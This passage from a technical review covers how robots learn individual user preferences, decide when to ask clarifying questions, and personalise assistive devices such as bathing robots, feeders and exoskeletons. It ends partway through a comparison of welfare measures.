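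They then used IRL to learn a reward for each type. The planner observes the state of the workbench but not the person's type, so it keeps a probability for each type and updates it as the task goes on. It looks for a policy with the highest expected reward over the whole task. Unlike a policy based on one fixed merged reward, this policy can respond to later evidence about the type. The robot can also wait, because doing nothing is one of the available actions.

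The participants usually repeated the placements they had demonstrated, so the researchers used simulated workers to test how the robot responded to surprises. Each simulated worker copied a participant's recorded actions but sometimes placed a screw at random. In 100 simulations per participant, they compared their planner with an earlier method that learned only from that participant's demonstrations. The two performed similarly when the worker followed the recording. As random placements became more common, the earlier method got worse but the new planner did not, because it learned its rewards from all participants of the same type. This evidence of robustness comes from simulation, though human data support the two types.

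In the second task, the robot holds a large box while a person refinishes its left and right sides. Demonstrations from six people produced two types of user, those who do the left side first and those who do the right side first. The robot tracked the person's hand to estimate which type it was working with. In one reported run, the worker first moved right. The robot stayed still, although the right-first type had become more likely. The worker then moved left, and the robot brought the left side within reach. Moving at the first sign would have presented the wrong side. The researchers demonstrated the idea but did not compare the robot with others.

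The 2015 conference version by Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, reported a larger human trial. Fifteen people provided the demonstrations, which produced four types, and another 36 worked with the robot. The analysis covers 30 of those 36, because two left survey questions blank and the researchers removed four more at random to keep the groups balanced. Each participant worked with three versions of the robot: one that followed spoken commands, one that planned with expert-written rewards, and one that planned with learned rewards.

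Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions with either planning version than with spoken commands. They also found the robot more responsive with learned rewards than with the expert's. Average completion times were 102.8 seconds with learned rewards, 111.4 with the expert's and 107.4 with spoken commands, but the differences were not statistically significant. Times varied much less with learned rewards than with spoken commands (standard deviations of 8.3 and 33.0 seconds).

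The benefit of using learned rewards depended on how hard the robot was to direct. From one of the four working positions, a few simple commands were enough, and commanding the robot was significantly faster than using the learned rewards. From two others, people struggled to work out the right commands, and using the learned rewards was faster. Some participants still preferred to keep control.

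The researchers told participants where to stand and which side of the box to refinish, so the robot inferred how people wanted to carry out an assigned job rather than a preference they had brought to it. Each person worked from all four positions, so a type described one run of the task, and the robot would have gained little by remembering it as a trait of the person.

### Asking when several actions look plausible

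Many robots now use a language model to plan from spoken or written instructions. "Put the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if there are two bowls, and language models can be confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when such a robot should ask. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score. The robot keeps the options that score above a threshold, acts if only one is left, and otherwise asks the person to choose.

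The threshold comes from **conformal prediction**, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. Suppose the designers have 99 scenarios and want the robot to succeed at least 85% of the time. They record the model's confidence in the correct option for each scenario and sort these scores from highest to lowest. The 85th score becomes the threshold. In a new scenario of the same kind, the correct option's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it reaches the threshold at least 85% of the time. This works even if the confidence scores are poor, though the robot will then ask more often.

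If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives routes A, B and C scores of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.1, the cup robot asks whether the user wants A or B. It doesn't consider that both groups would accept C.

Over a task with several steps, one decision affects what the robot faces next, so the scenarios within a task are not independent. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, using the lowest confidence that the model gave to a correct step. In simulated tests with a target of 85%, KnowNo came closer to the target than the other methods. The tests on physical robots gave these results:

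| | Sorting food (several steps) | Kitchen tasks (one step) |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plan | 76% | 87% |
| Completed task | 74% | 76% |
| Completed task without asking | 38% | 51% |
| Trials in which KnowNo asked | 92% | 67% |

Asking helped a lot, but the robot asked in most trials. In the food test, the researchers simulated a person who liked healthy food, so the results don't show how a real user would feel about the questions.

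The guarantee requires new scenarios to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. It also assumes that the person answers truthfully and that the robot describes the scene correctly to the language model and can carry out the chosen plan. In the kitchen, the robot's plan was correct 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

The guarantee is also an average, so a robot that always fails a group making up 10% of its users could still meet an 85% target. The guarantee counts every failure equally, whether the robot spills hot coffee or puts a block on the wrong side of a bowl.

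### When the robot cannot do what the user wants

Even when a user's answer is clear, the robot may lack the skill to act on it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends conformal prediction to this case. The robot samples ten possible action sequences, predicts what each would do, and has a vision-language model describe the results. The same kind of model then rates the descriptions, along with "none of the above". If only one action passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the corrections.

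The raw confidence scores made the robot ask too often. When the researchers told the model to reason step by step first, it judged nearly every instruction ambiguous, and some versions asked almost every time. It worked better to have the model list what the user might want, such as the left or right hole for "my dominant-hand side", and rate each action for each possible wish. The method then averages the ratings, weighted by the probability of each wish, much as the cup robot averages over groups.

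On a real arm, clarification raised success on ambiguous instructions by a further 15 percentage points over a version without calibration. On the cup task, a person had to intervene in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person decided when to step in and 16% with an older method based on disagreement between policies. The researchers counted each question as one step of intervention, so these figures don't measure how annoying the questions were. The guarantee also assumes that the descriptions match what the actions would do.

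Other recent methods look for signs that a robot needs help while it is moving. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a model to use the uncertainty in a vision-language-action policy's successive outputs to recognise when the policy needs help. Training was most reliable with detailed labels of when help was needed. Conformal prediction worked less well, which the researchers see as a reason to develop methods for policies that act over time. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for requesting help by running complete tasks and checking whether they succeed. This accounts for uncertain early movements that can cause later failures, and ignores uncertainty that does not affect the result.

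### Asking until one plan is good enough

A robot does not need to ask what a user wants if all the plausible preferences lead to the same action. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a robot that puts groceries in a refrigerator. The user gives two demonstrations. A language model proposes five preferences that fit them, such as "fruit on the top shelf", and the robot makes a plan for each. A plan's reward under a given preference is the share of objects it places according to that preference.

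The robot stops asking when it has a plan ξ for which

Σᵢ P(θᵢ) × [best plan's reward under θᵢ − reward of ξ under θᵢ] ≤ ε

The term in brackets is how much the user would lose if θᵢ were their real preference. If every plan's average loss is too large, the robot asks the yes-or-no question with the largest expected information gain.

The researchers set ε to 0.07. If the cup robot used this rule, its only plans would be A and B, because the method makes one plan per preference and C is nobody's favourite. After two answers for B, B's expected loss would be 0.09, so the robot would ask a third time. Adding C would allow a compromise, but C's expected loss is always 0.3, so the designers would also have to accept a much larger ε.

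Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the chosen plan can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ Nε + 2ε_realization + ε_planner

N is the number of candidate preferences, and the other two terms allow for an imperfect match to the user's preference and an imperfect planner. With N = 5 and ε = 0.07, the first term alone is 0.35, so the robot could misplace about a third of the objects and still meet the guarantee. The proof also assumes that one candidate is equivalent to the user's real preference and that the user's answers always agree with it.

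In 100 simulated cases, APRICOT found the right preference 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. A method that never asked was right 35% of the time, and one that left all the decisions to a language model was right 39% of the time and asked far more questions.

Another language model played the user, and its mistakes caused about a fifth of the 42 failures. When preferences were more complex, asking too many questions lowered accuracy, since every extra question was another chance for a wrong answer. A real person would make different mistakes, so the best number of questions might be different.

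### Weighing a question against its cost

APRICOT considers the user's possible losses when it decides whether to stop, but it chooses its questions by information gain, which may not improve its decisions. For example, asking whether someone takes milk may settle a complete uncertainty about milk without helping to choose a route. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, which chooses questions by how much the answer should improve the result. REVOIR has a language model suggest what the user might want, simulates answers to possible questions, and estimates how well the assistant would do after each answer. It asks only if this estimate, minus a penalty for asking, is better than the estimate for acting immediately. *MIGU* (2026) uses the same comparison for a robot arm that can ask one question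 about which object the user means.

The main household test was a text simulation of cooking tasks in which users had preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. A method that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR only matched that method, but with an eleventh of the questions. The users were simulated here too, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

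Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also allow for users who correct the assistant after it acts. Suppose the cup robot sets off on route A, and a user who wants B can redirect it, which subtracts 0.2 from the value of the result. At p = 0.6, the user redirects it 40% of the time, so setting off is worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92. If asking first subtracts 0.1, it is worth 0.9, so the robot should set off. If a correction subtracts 0.3 instead, setting off is worth only 0.88, and the robot should ask. In a test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR was the only method that needed less clarification in total when users could correct it afterwards.

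A robot can rely on corrections only if people speak up and it can undo what it has done. Someone may tolerate an uncomfortable route rather than interrupt, and the robot cannot undo a spill.

### Users who fit no known type

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the groups in the model. If a new user's behaviour has a probability of 0.001 under Group 1 and 0.0001 under Group 2, the rule gives a 94% probability that the user belongs to Group 1. Neither group explains the behaviour well, but the percentages don't show this.

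One remedy is to reserve some probability for an unknown type. Suppose the robot reserves 5%, and a very general model of behaviour gives the user's actions a probability of 0.02. The unknown type then has a probability of 62%, which gives the robot a reason to ask an open question or let the person take over. The result depends on the general model, which the designers have to choose. KnowNo and the method of Yuan and colleagues include "none of the above" for the same purpose.

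In about a quarter of APRICOT's failures, none of its five candidates captured the user's real preference, so more questions about those five could not have found it. *MIGU* can also miss what a user wants because, to save computation, it keeps only the most likely possibilities that together reach 90% probability. An unusual wish may fall in the remaining 10%.

A user who fits no group can also keep the robot asking questions indefinitely. Someone who likes A and B equally may pick each half the time. In the cup example, one answer for each leaves the probability at 0.6, where it started, so the robot might never reach 0.1 or 0.9. It needs a limit on the number of questions, and it should treat a long run of mixed answers as a sign that the user has no strong preference or wants something else.

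Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest using a type only as a starting point and then adjusting the robot's behaviour to the individual. This would help a user who is close to a known type, but the robot would still need a way to detect users who are far from every type.

### Wishes that change

A robot that treats a user's type as permanent needs more and more contrary evidence to change its estimate as consistent answers accumulate. After ten answers for B, the user would need to give about ten answers for A to return the cup robot to its initial estimate. Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed that each person's type stayed constant between the demonstrations and the task, and the participants' questionnaire answers supported this. However, both took place in the same experiment, so the result provides little evidence about whether a person's type would be the same the following week.

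The robot can allow for change by moving its estimate toward uncertainty between trips. If there is a probability h that the user has switched groups since yesterday, then:

new p = (1 − h)p + h(1 − p)

Suppose h = 0.1 and the robot learned yesterday that the user was in Group 2. Today p is 0.1, and tomorrow it will be 0.18. If a decisive question carries a penalty of 0.1, asking and taking route B are equally good today. If the robot takes route B, it should ask again tomorrow. Even a user who never changes groups would then have to answer every other day. The robot can ask less often by estimating h for each person, or by looking for a reason behind the changes, such as the time of day.

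### The burden of repeated questions

In the cup example, every question bothers the user equally, but the tenth interruption in a morning is probably more annoying than the first. The form of the question also matters. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested ways to personalise robots for people with paralysis. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 questions, and the researchers stopped the session after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Participants found it much less demanding to describe what they wanted in their own words.

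Choosing questions purely for information can also make the robot seem not to be learning, as *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out. As its estimate of what the user wants improves, the robot picks comparisons whose answers it still can't predict, and these need not include behaviour that the user would like.

Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, studied when to ask. Eighteen people wore smart glasses while putting away household objects in a laboratory set up as a home, and taught a robot who owned each object, how they used it and where it belonged. In one round, they decided what to explain. In another, the robot asked questions after they had finished, and in a third, it asked while they were handling the objects. The ratings below run from 1 to 7, and lower is better:

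| | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Effort of tracking what the robot still lacks | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Need to recall the situation | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The robot's questions made it easier to know what to teach, and asking during the task meant people did not have to remember what they had done. Overall workload did not differ significantly. There was weak evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive.

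Some participants preferred to answer the robot's questions while they were holding the object, and others wanted to postpone them until they had finished. This suggests that a robot should let people answer later. The participants were aged 19 to 33, the sessions lasted about an hour, and the robot asked at most three questions about each object, so the study doesn't show how people would feel after a month of questions.

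## Fitting assistive robots to individual users

Assistive robots wash, feed or support people who may be unable to push the robot away or finish the task themselves. A wrong guess about what they want can hurt them, and answering questions can take energy they don't have. Researchers have therefore tried to fit these robots to individuals using very little feedback. Their studies also give some direct evidence of how much people differ.

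### Ordering conflicting touches

A robot that washes someone in bed often has to lean over them. While its hand wipes the person's upper arm, its forearm may rest on their chest and its elbow against their shoulder. Lifting the forearm off the chest can press the elbow harder into the shoulder.

Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, treat this as a problem of putting goals in order. The robot has one goal for following its planned path and another for each body part it touches. The goal for a body part penalises any force above the person's comfort limit there:

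penalty = max(0, force − comfort limit)

With a weighted reward like the cup robot's, a large gain on one goal can outweigh a small loss on another. PrioriTouch instead ranks the goals in a strict order. The robot pursues the first goal, then uses whatever freedom of movement remains for the second, and so on. Many robot arms can move their elbow while their hand stays still, so the robot may be able to relieve pressure on the shoulder without lifting the sponge. But if the first few goals use up all the freedom of movement, the robot can't pursue the later ones.

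Seven body parts can go in 5,040 different orders, far too many to try out on a person. PrioriTouch fills the order one place at a time and gives each remaining candidate a score:

score = predicted reward + α × uncertainty

The second term makes the robot try options it knows little about, and α controls how strongly. The prediction depends on the current forces and the distance from the planned path. It also depends on which places in the order are already filled, because each goal near the top leaves less freedom for the rest. The reward is higher when the order prioritizes the body part the person complained about, and lower when a force exceeds its comfort limit.

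A complaint can be as simple as "my stomach hurts a bit", which the software turns into a request for slightly less force on the abdomen. The robot then moves away, copies the situation into a simulation and tries different orders there, so the person doesn't have to endure the bad ones. These simulation pauses averaged 52 seconds and fell to about 30 as the robot's estimates improved.

The robot's initial comfort limits come from a survey of 98 adults aged 32 to 77, of whom 49 reported a disability. Respondents looked at a sketch of a soft, human-like helper and marked which of 37 body regions it could touch. They chose the arms and hands most often, and very few chose the buttocks or genitals. To set the initial limit for each body part, the researchers multiplied its published pain limit by 0.7 and by how often people chose that part relative to the most popular one. If people chose the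 abdomen half as often as the arms, its limit would start at 35% of its pain limit.

This is a cautious start, but the number of people who accept touch somewhere doesn't show how firm a touch any of them would like. If half the people accept normal pressure on the abdomen and the other half want none, the formula gives everyone a pressure in between.

In simulated bed baths with three simulated users, PrioriTouch exceeded comfort limits significantly less often than a fixed order of goals did. It also did better than a simple rule that reordered the goals by how far each force exceeded its limit. Eight people tried PrioriTouch and the simple rule on a real bed. None had visible mobility limitations, so the researchers asked them to act as if they had limited mobility. Seven of the eight preferred PrioriTouch. If people had no real preference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about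 7% of the time.

The ratings, out of 5, suggest that PrioriTouch's advantage was mostly in how well the robot washed participants. PrioriTouch scored 3.06 for task performance, against 2.53 for the simple rule. The differences were smaller for comfort (4.82 against 4.65) and safety (4.65 against 4.59). The researchers compared PrioriTouch with a fixed order only in simulation, so the human study doesn't show how much people gain from having an order of their own.

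### Describing a preference in words

Madan and colleagues also tested how people want to give feedback. Eleven people aged 21 to 28, without mobility limitations, either described their discomfort or named a change in force in newtons. Ten preferred describing their discomfort, and they found this significantly less demanding.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* reports a study of spoken and written feedback from ten of the people such robots are meant for, all with partial or complete paralysis that limited the use of their arms. They watched videos of a mobile robot fetching objects for a meal, then commented in their own words. The researchers wanted to learn how fast the robot should move, how far away it should stay and how often it should announce what it was doing. Comments ranged from 4 to 226 words.

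A language model first sorts each comment, along with the person's medical background, under headings that occupational therapists use, such as physical abilities, surroundings and habits. This step is meant to find the reason behind a request, since someone may want a slower robot because they can't move out of its way quickly or because a fast one frightens them. The model then writes a default for each setting and any exceptions, such as keeping further away when approaching the person's left side. Finally, it turns these into decision trees made of yes-or-no questions, which a designer or therapist can read.

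Because language models make mistakes, the system produces ten versions of the rules, and a second model checks each for structural faults, such as a branch that leads nowhere. If all ten have faults, a person has to review the rules. The second model doesn't check whether the rules match what the user wanted.

The method limits users' effort mainly by asking for one round of comments instead of a long series of choices. Participants took an average of 6 minutes 16 seconds. They compared only about 41 pairs of settings in the 30 minutes allowed for that task.

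But comparing every pair is a weak baseline, because methods that select which questions to ask need far fewer. A short questionnaire was a stronger baseline and took only 4 minutes 10 seconds, though participants found it more mentally and physically demanding than using their own words. Average effort and frustration were slightly lower with the questionnaire, but only because of one participant who had given their comments right after the exhausting pair comparisons. A questionnaire may be good enough when there are only three settings to choose. It becomes less practical as the robot learns more tasks, because each one needs new questions.

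Participants said the resulting rules suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe. But the robot never acted on the rules, and no participant compared their own with a standard set or with another participant's. The study is good evidence that its way of questioning people is less tiring, but it doesn't measure the benefit of personal rules. It also included only people who could speak or type, which excluded some of those who would find long questionnaires hardest.

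### Exoskeleton users who choose their own settings

People wearing a powered exoskeleton can feel the effect of a new setting within a few steps, so they can search for a good one themselves. Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, let 24 people do this while walking with a motor at each ankle. Half of them already knew about exoskeletons. Each person changed the strength and timing of the motors' push by touching a blank grid on a tablet, without being told what they were adjusting.

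The researchers rearranged the grid for every test, so participants couldn't find their favourite spot from memory. They still returned to their preferred settings by trial and error, according to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020* (2022). This works like the repeated-answer test and is good evidence that the differences between people were more than random error. Height and weight, which experts often use to set up such devices, did not predict what people chose, and nobody chose the strongest push available.

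The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022) reports that first-time users took an average of 1 minute 45 seconds to find their preferred settings. They wanted more help as they gained experience, and people already familiar with exoskeletons wanted much more than beginners did. Some of the variation between users therefore reflects their experience with the device, and a setting saved on the first day may soon be out of date.

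Tuning takes longer when there are more settings. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tuned four timings of a hip exoskeleton to the preferences of 11 people. None had a walking impairment or had used an exoskeleton before. Tuning took 10.9 minutes on average, and their preferred timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride.

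These preferences may be less precise than the first group's. People typically tried about 30 settings and nearly always changed one timing at a time, so they could easily miss a good combination. Everyone began from the same starting point, and some explored in only one direction from it. Schäfer and colleagues suggest having the software guide the search.

In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used software to choose which versions of a hip exoskeleton each user tried. The exoskeleton had six settings. In each round, the user walked with two versions and picked the better one, and the software used all the answers so far to estimate how much the user would like untried versions. It explored widely in early rounds and stayed closer to what the user had liked in later ones. If the user had no preference,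 the software recorded one vote for each version. This left the estimated values unchanged but reduced their uncertainty, so the software moved on to other pairs.

Five able-bodied people each made 20 comparisons per session, which took about 21 minutes. Afterwards they chose the fitted version over a random one 90.7% of the time. The software had clearly learned something about them, but random settings are much easier to improve on than a good standard setting.

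### Comfort and measured effort

With exoskeletons, researchers can also compare users' stated preferences with a measured benefit. The usual measure is metabolic cost, the energy the body uses, which researchers calculate from the oxygen a person breathes in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out. Measuring it takes minutes for each exoskeleton setting, and the person has to wear a mask.

Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, found a faster way to estimate it. Using earlier laboratory data from ten people and about 3,600 settings, they trained a model to predict which of two settings saves more energy:

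P(setting 1 saves more) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(x₁ − x₂)))

Here x₁ and x₂ describe the ankle's movement and the exoskeleton's push under each setting, and w is a list of learned weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, except that measurements of energy use replace a rater's answers. The exoskeleton can therefore adapt to someone without their having to answer any questions.

Ten people who each had at least eight hours of practice with such devices walked outdoors for an hour while the exoskeleton adjusted itself. In a later test, they walked 9% faster and used 17% less energy per distance than in normal shoes. Despite these gains, only six of the ten said they would choose the exoskeleton over normal shoes if they walked the course again.

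Young, Foss and colleagues (2017) tested the relationship directly in *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*. Ten able-bodied people walked with a hip exoskeleton for ten minutes in each of nine conditions. The exoskeleton helped them swing the leg forward in four conditions and push it back in another four, each time at a different point in the stride. In the ninth, the exoskeleton was off. During each condition, the researchers asked participants whether it was better than the one before.

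The participants' answers did not correlate with metabolic cost (p = 0.752). Nine of the ten participants preferred help with the forward swing, though help with pushing back tended to save more energy. However, participants usually preferred having the power on, and every powered condition reduced the average metabolic cost.

This last result affects how to interpret the studies in which people chose their own settings. Schäfer and colleagues found that the preferred settings lowered metabolic cost by 16.6% compared with wearing the exoskeleton without power. Liu and colleagues reported a reduction of about 15% compared with unassisted walking, in tests with two or three people. If most reasonable settings save energy, a preferred setting would do so even if energy played no part in the choice, so these reductions may not show that people can feel which settings save energy.

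A better test is to move away from the preferred setting and see whether the user expends more energy. Schäfer and colleagues shifted each timing earlier and later by 4% and 8% of a stride, and found no significant change in energy use. People seem able to avoid bad settings, but may choose among the good ones for comfort or stability. The test could have missed small changes, since breathing measurements are noisy and the researchers shifted only one timing at a time.

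Users might care about more than saving energy. If designers treat energy saved as the true reward, every other preference looks like a mistake, just as Group 2 looks biased if the cup robot treats speed as the goal. But comfort during a short session may be a poor guide to someone's health or mobility years later. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* notes that nobody knows whether users prefer settings that are good for them in the long term.

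A method designed to optimise comfort can still miss what a person likes. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, one user repeatedly judged whether each setting was better or worse than the last, and the software used these answers to search for the most comfortable one. When the user later compared the result with two other settings, they preferred the one the search had started from. This is a single case, but it shows why the final setting should be tested against simple alternatives.

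### Personal settings against a good average

Fitting a robot to each user takes effort, so personal settings have to beat a standard setting by enough to justify it. The clearest evidence that they can comes from Slade and colleagues' laboratory test with nine people. The personal settings were, on average, the same as the standard one, yet they saved significantly more energy, so their advantage came from matching each person rather than from a better average setting.

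Outdoors, personal settings gave about twice the benefit of the standard ones, but that comparison is less fair because the standard settings came from treadmill walking, and people benefited from stronger pushes outdoors. Some of the gain may have come from adjusting the exoskeleton to outdoor walking rather than to the individual.

Young and colleagues' data show another way to overestimate the gain. The best single timing for the group lowered metabolic cost by 8.4% for pushing back and 6.1% for swinging forward. Choosing each person's best timing raised these figures to 10.3% and 9.7%. But the researchers picked the lowest of four noisy measurements for each person, which would look better than the average even if all four timings were equally good. They would have had to measure the chosen timings again to find the real gain. Still, a bad timing did seem to matter for some people. One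 participant used 3.91 watts per kilogram with the power off, 3.64 with the best forward-swing timing and 4.25 with the worst.

A standard setting may sometimes be enough. In *Characterizing the relationship between peak assistance torque and metabolic cost reduction*, runners with ankle exoskeletons all preferred similar timing, which suggests that one timing could work nearly as well for everyone as individual tuning.

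*The impact of gait pattern personalization on the perception* describes an exoskeleton that moves the user's legs along a fixed path. The researchers predicted a natural path for each of ten unimpaired people from their body measurements, other personal data and walking speed. The participants rated these paths no better than an average path or one chosen at random. They rated later trials as more comfortable and natural than the first, whichever path they followed, so getting used to the machine seems to have mattered more than the fit. The lack of benefit from personalized paths agrees with the finding that height and weight did not predict which ankle settings people liked. Asking or observing users may therefore be more useful than measuring their bodies.

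Most of these walkers had no impairment, and people who need help walking may vary more. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, a study of older adults, the effect of fitted assistance on metabolic cost ranged from a 40.6% reduction to a 5.5% increase. *Bilateral hip exoskeleton assistance enables faster walking* cites a study of stroke survivors in which assisting both hips increased average walking speed by 17.6%, compared with 11.1% for assisting one, but the better option differed from person to person.

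### How much control people want

Users can agree about the result and still disagree about how much of the work the robot should do. Many assistive robots use shared control, in which a weight α sets how much the robot's own command counts:

command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

The robot's share of control, α, ranges from 0, where the person does everything, to 1, where the robot does. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) explains that with too little help, the person has to work hard, and with too much, they may lose the sense of being in control. The best α therefore depends on how easily the person can steer the robot and how much they mind giving up control. It also depends on whether averaging the person's and the robot's commands is safe.

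If people set α themselves, their choice can be hard to interpret. One person may turn the help down to do more for themselves, and another because the robot keeps reaching for the wrong cup. Better predictions would lead the second person to turn the help up again, but perhaps not the first. Designers should therefore check how well the robot is predicting before they treat a low α as a wish for independence.

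Choosing the settings doesn't necessarily make people feel in control. Schäfer and colleagues asked their 11 participants to rate their sense of control over their walking. The average rating was 0.80 out of 1 with the exoskeleton unpowered and 0.49 with the settings the participants had chosen, and the rating fell for all but one of them. Some of this loss is probably unavoidable when a motor moves your legs. The researchers didn't test whether people minded it.

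Full control can also be a burden, because robot arms have more possible movements than most people can steer at once. Some users therefore have to switch between modes, such as moving the arm and rotating the wrist, and a simple reach can take a long series of commands. Someone with paralysis may find each command tiring, and they can't attend to anything else while giving it.

Feeding is a good example because the same small decision comes up dozens of times in a meal. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) reports that the automated feeders on the market all made the user trigger each bite, and gives this as a key reason few people had adopted them. Triggering bites is difficult for some people with cognitive disabilities and inconvenient for anyone trying to hold a conversation.

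*WAFFLE* (2025) tested a robot that uses wearable sensors to detect chewing and offers the next bite when it stops. Fifteen people ate with this robot, with one that offered food at fixed intervals and with one that waited for them to open their mouths. They did this both alone and in company. The table shows how many considered the timing appropriate:

| | Fixed intervals | Open mouth | Wearable sensors |
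|---|---|---|---|
| Eating alone | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Eating in company | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

People could control the robot simply by opening their mouths, and this worked for everyone who ate alone. It worked less well in company, perhaps because people also open their mouths to talk. Feeding at fixed intervals, which gave people no control, worked better in company than alone. In company, the methods differed by only two people, so the results don't establish which is best there. But the same person may want a different amount of control at a family dinner than at breakfast alone. Two people with motor impairments also tried the wearable sensors, and both found the timing appropriate.

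Other feeding systems let the user decide how to share the work. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes FEAST, a 2025 system for use at home. Users say or type what they want, and a language model changes the robot's plan to match. They can also invent their own gestures to control it, which helps people who can make only certain movements. An occupational therapist who had never used FEAST completed a series of changes, so making them doesn't require an engineer. The paper also describes another robot that fed people in homes, offices and cafeterias. Long trials there showed that such robots can make users more independent and give them more control over meals.

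These differences affect when a robot should ask. The cup robot might ask someone who doesn't mind questions but take the compromise route for someone who finds them tiring, even if both want the same route. Some people may enjoy deciding, so being asked makes the trip better for them. A robot that uses the same penalty for asking with everyone will ask some users too often and others too rarely.

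### Too few people to find groups

All these results could suggest that a few standard types of user would be enough, but the studies are too small to find such types. If a group makes up 10% of users, a study with n participants has a 0.9ⁿ chance of including nobody from it:

| Study | Participants | Chance of missing a 10% group |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, exoskeleton | 5 | 59% |
| Madan and colleagues, bed bath | 8 | 43% |
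| *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* | 10 | 35% |
| Schäfer and colleagues, exoskeleton | 11 | 31% |
| Ingraham and colleagues, exoskeleton | 24 | 8% |
| Madan and colleagues, touch survey | 98 | Less than 0.01% |

The calculation assumes that participants are a random sample of users. Most of these studies recruited people without the relevant disability, so they could miss a group of users no matter how many participants they had.

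One member isn't enough to identify a group either, because that person could be unusual. A study would need 78 people to have a 90% chance of including at least five members of a group that makes up 10% of users. Comparing groups that researchers define in advance is easier, as Ingraham and colleagues did with people who knew about exoskeletons and people who didn't. Their comparison shows that prior knowledge matters, but not how many types of user there are.

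Recruiting so many people and getting enough feedback from each is hard. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that preference data are expensive to collect and that users tire quickly when providing them. Kim and colleagues proposed sorting exoskeleton users into groups, but they tested their method on four simulated walking and running robots.

Madan and colleagues' touch survey is the exception. It covered 98 people and 37 body regions, which might be enough to show whether people fall into a few types, such as those who accept touch only on their arms and those who accept it almost anywhere. The researchers instead combined the answers into one starting point for everyone. Any groups found in the survey would still need testing with a real robot, because people may feel differently about being touched than they imagined.

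## Choosing one objective, a few, or one per user

The best number of objectives for a robot to learn depends on how users group, how much feedback each user gives, and how many policies the maker has the resources to check. Someone also has to judge how much the majority should give up for the people whom a shared objective serves worst. Even a study large enough to reveal the groups would therefore not settle the number by itself.

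### Noise against fit

Suppose that users tell the cup robot how far from them it should pass, and each user answers several times. One user's answers scatter around the distance they really want with a standard deviation of 30 cm. The distances that different people want have a standard deviation of 10 cm, or 5 cm within groups of similar people. The robot can aim for the average of the user's own answers, of their group's answers or of everyone's. With many users, the typical errors are:

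| Answers per user | User's own average | Group's average | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| 20 | 6.7 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| 100 | 3 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |

After n answers, the user's own average has a typical error of 30/√n cm. It becomes more accurate than everyone's average after 9 answers and more accurate than the group's after 36. More answers don't reduce the other two errors, which come from real differences between people. The table understates the group average's error, because with only four answers per person the robot would put many people in the wrong group.

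A typical error also doesn't show which users have the largest errors. With a single objective, someone who wants 30 cm more distance than the average user gets an error of 30 cm, however much data the robot has.

### Three measures of welfare

To compare these options across a population, designers need a rule that turns everyone's rewards into one number. Economists call this number **welfare**, and three versions are common in this research.

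**Average welfare**, also called utilitarian welfare, is the mean of everyone's rewards. **Worst-off welfare**, or egalitarian welfare, is the lowest reward that anyone gets. **Nash welfare** is the geometric mean:

Nash welfare = (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

Here uᵢ is person i's reward. Nash welfare is zero if anyone gets zero. Otherwise, halving one person's reward cancels out doubling another's.

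In the original cup example, route C has the best average (0.7) and the best minimum (0.7). The measures start to disagree if C is worth only 0.3 to everyone. The table also includes a new route, E, which is slightly slower than A and passes slightly further away:

| Route | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) | Average | Worst-off | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
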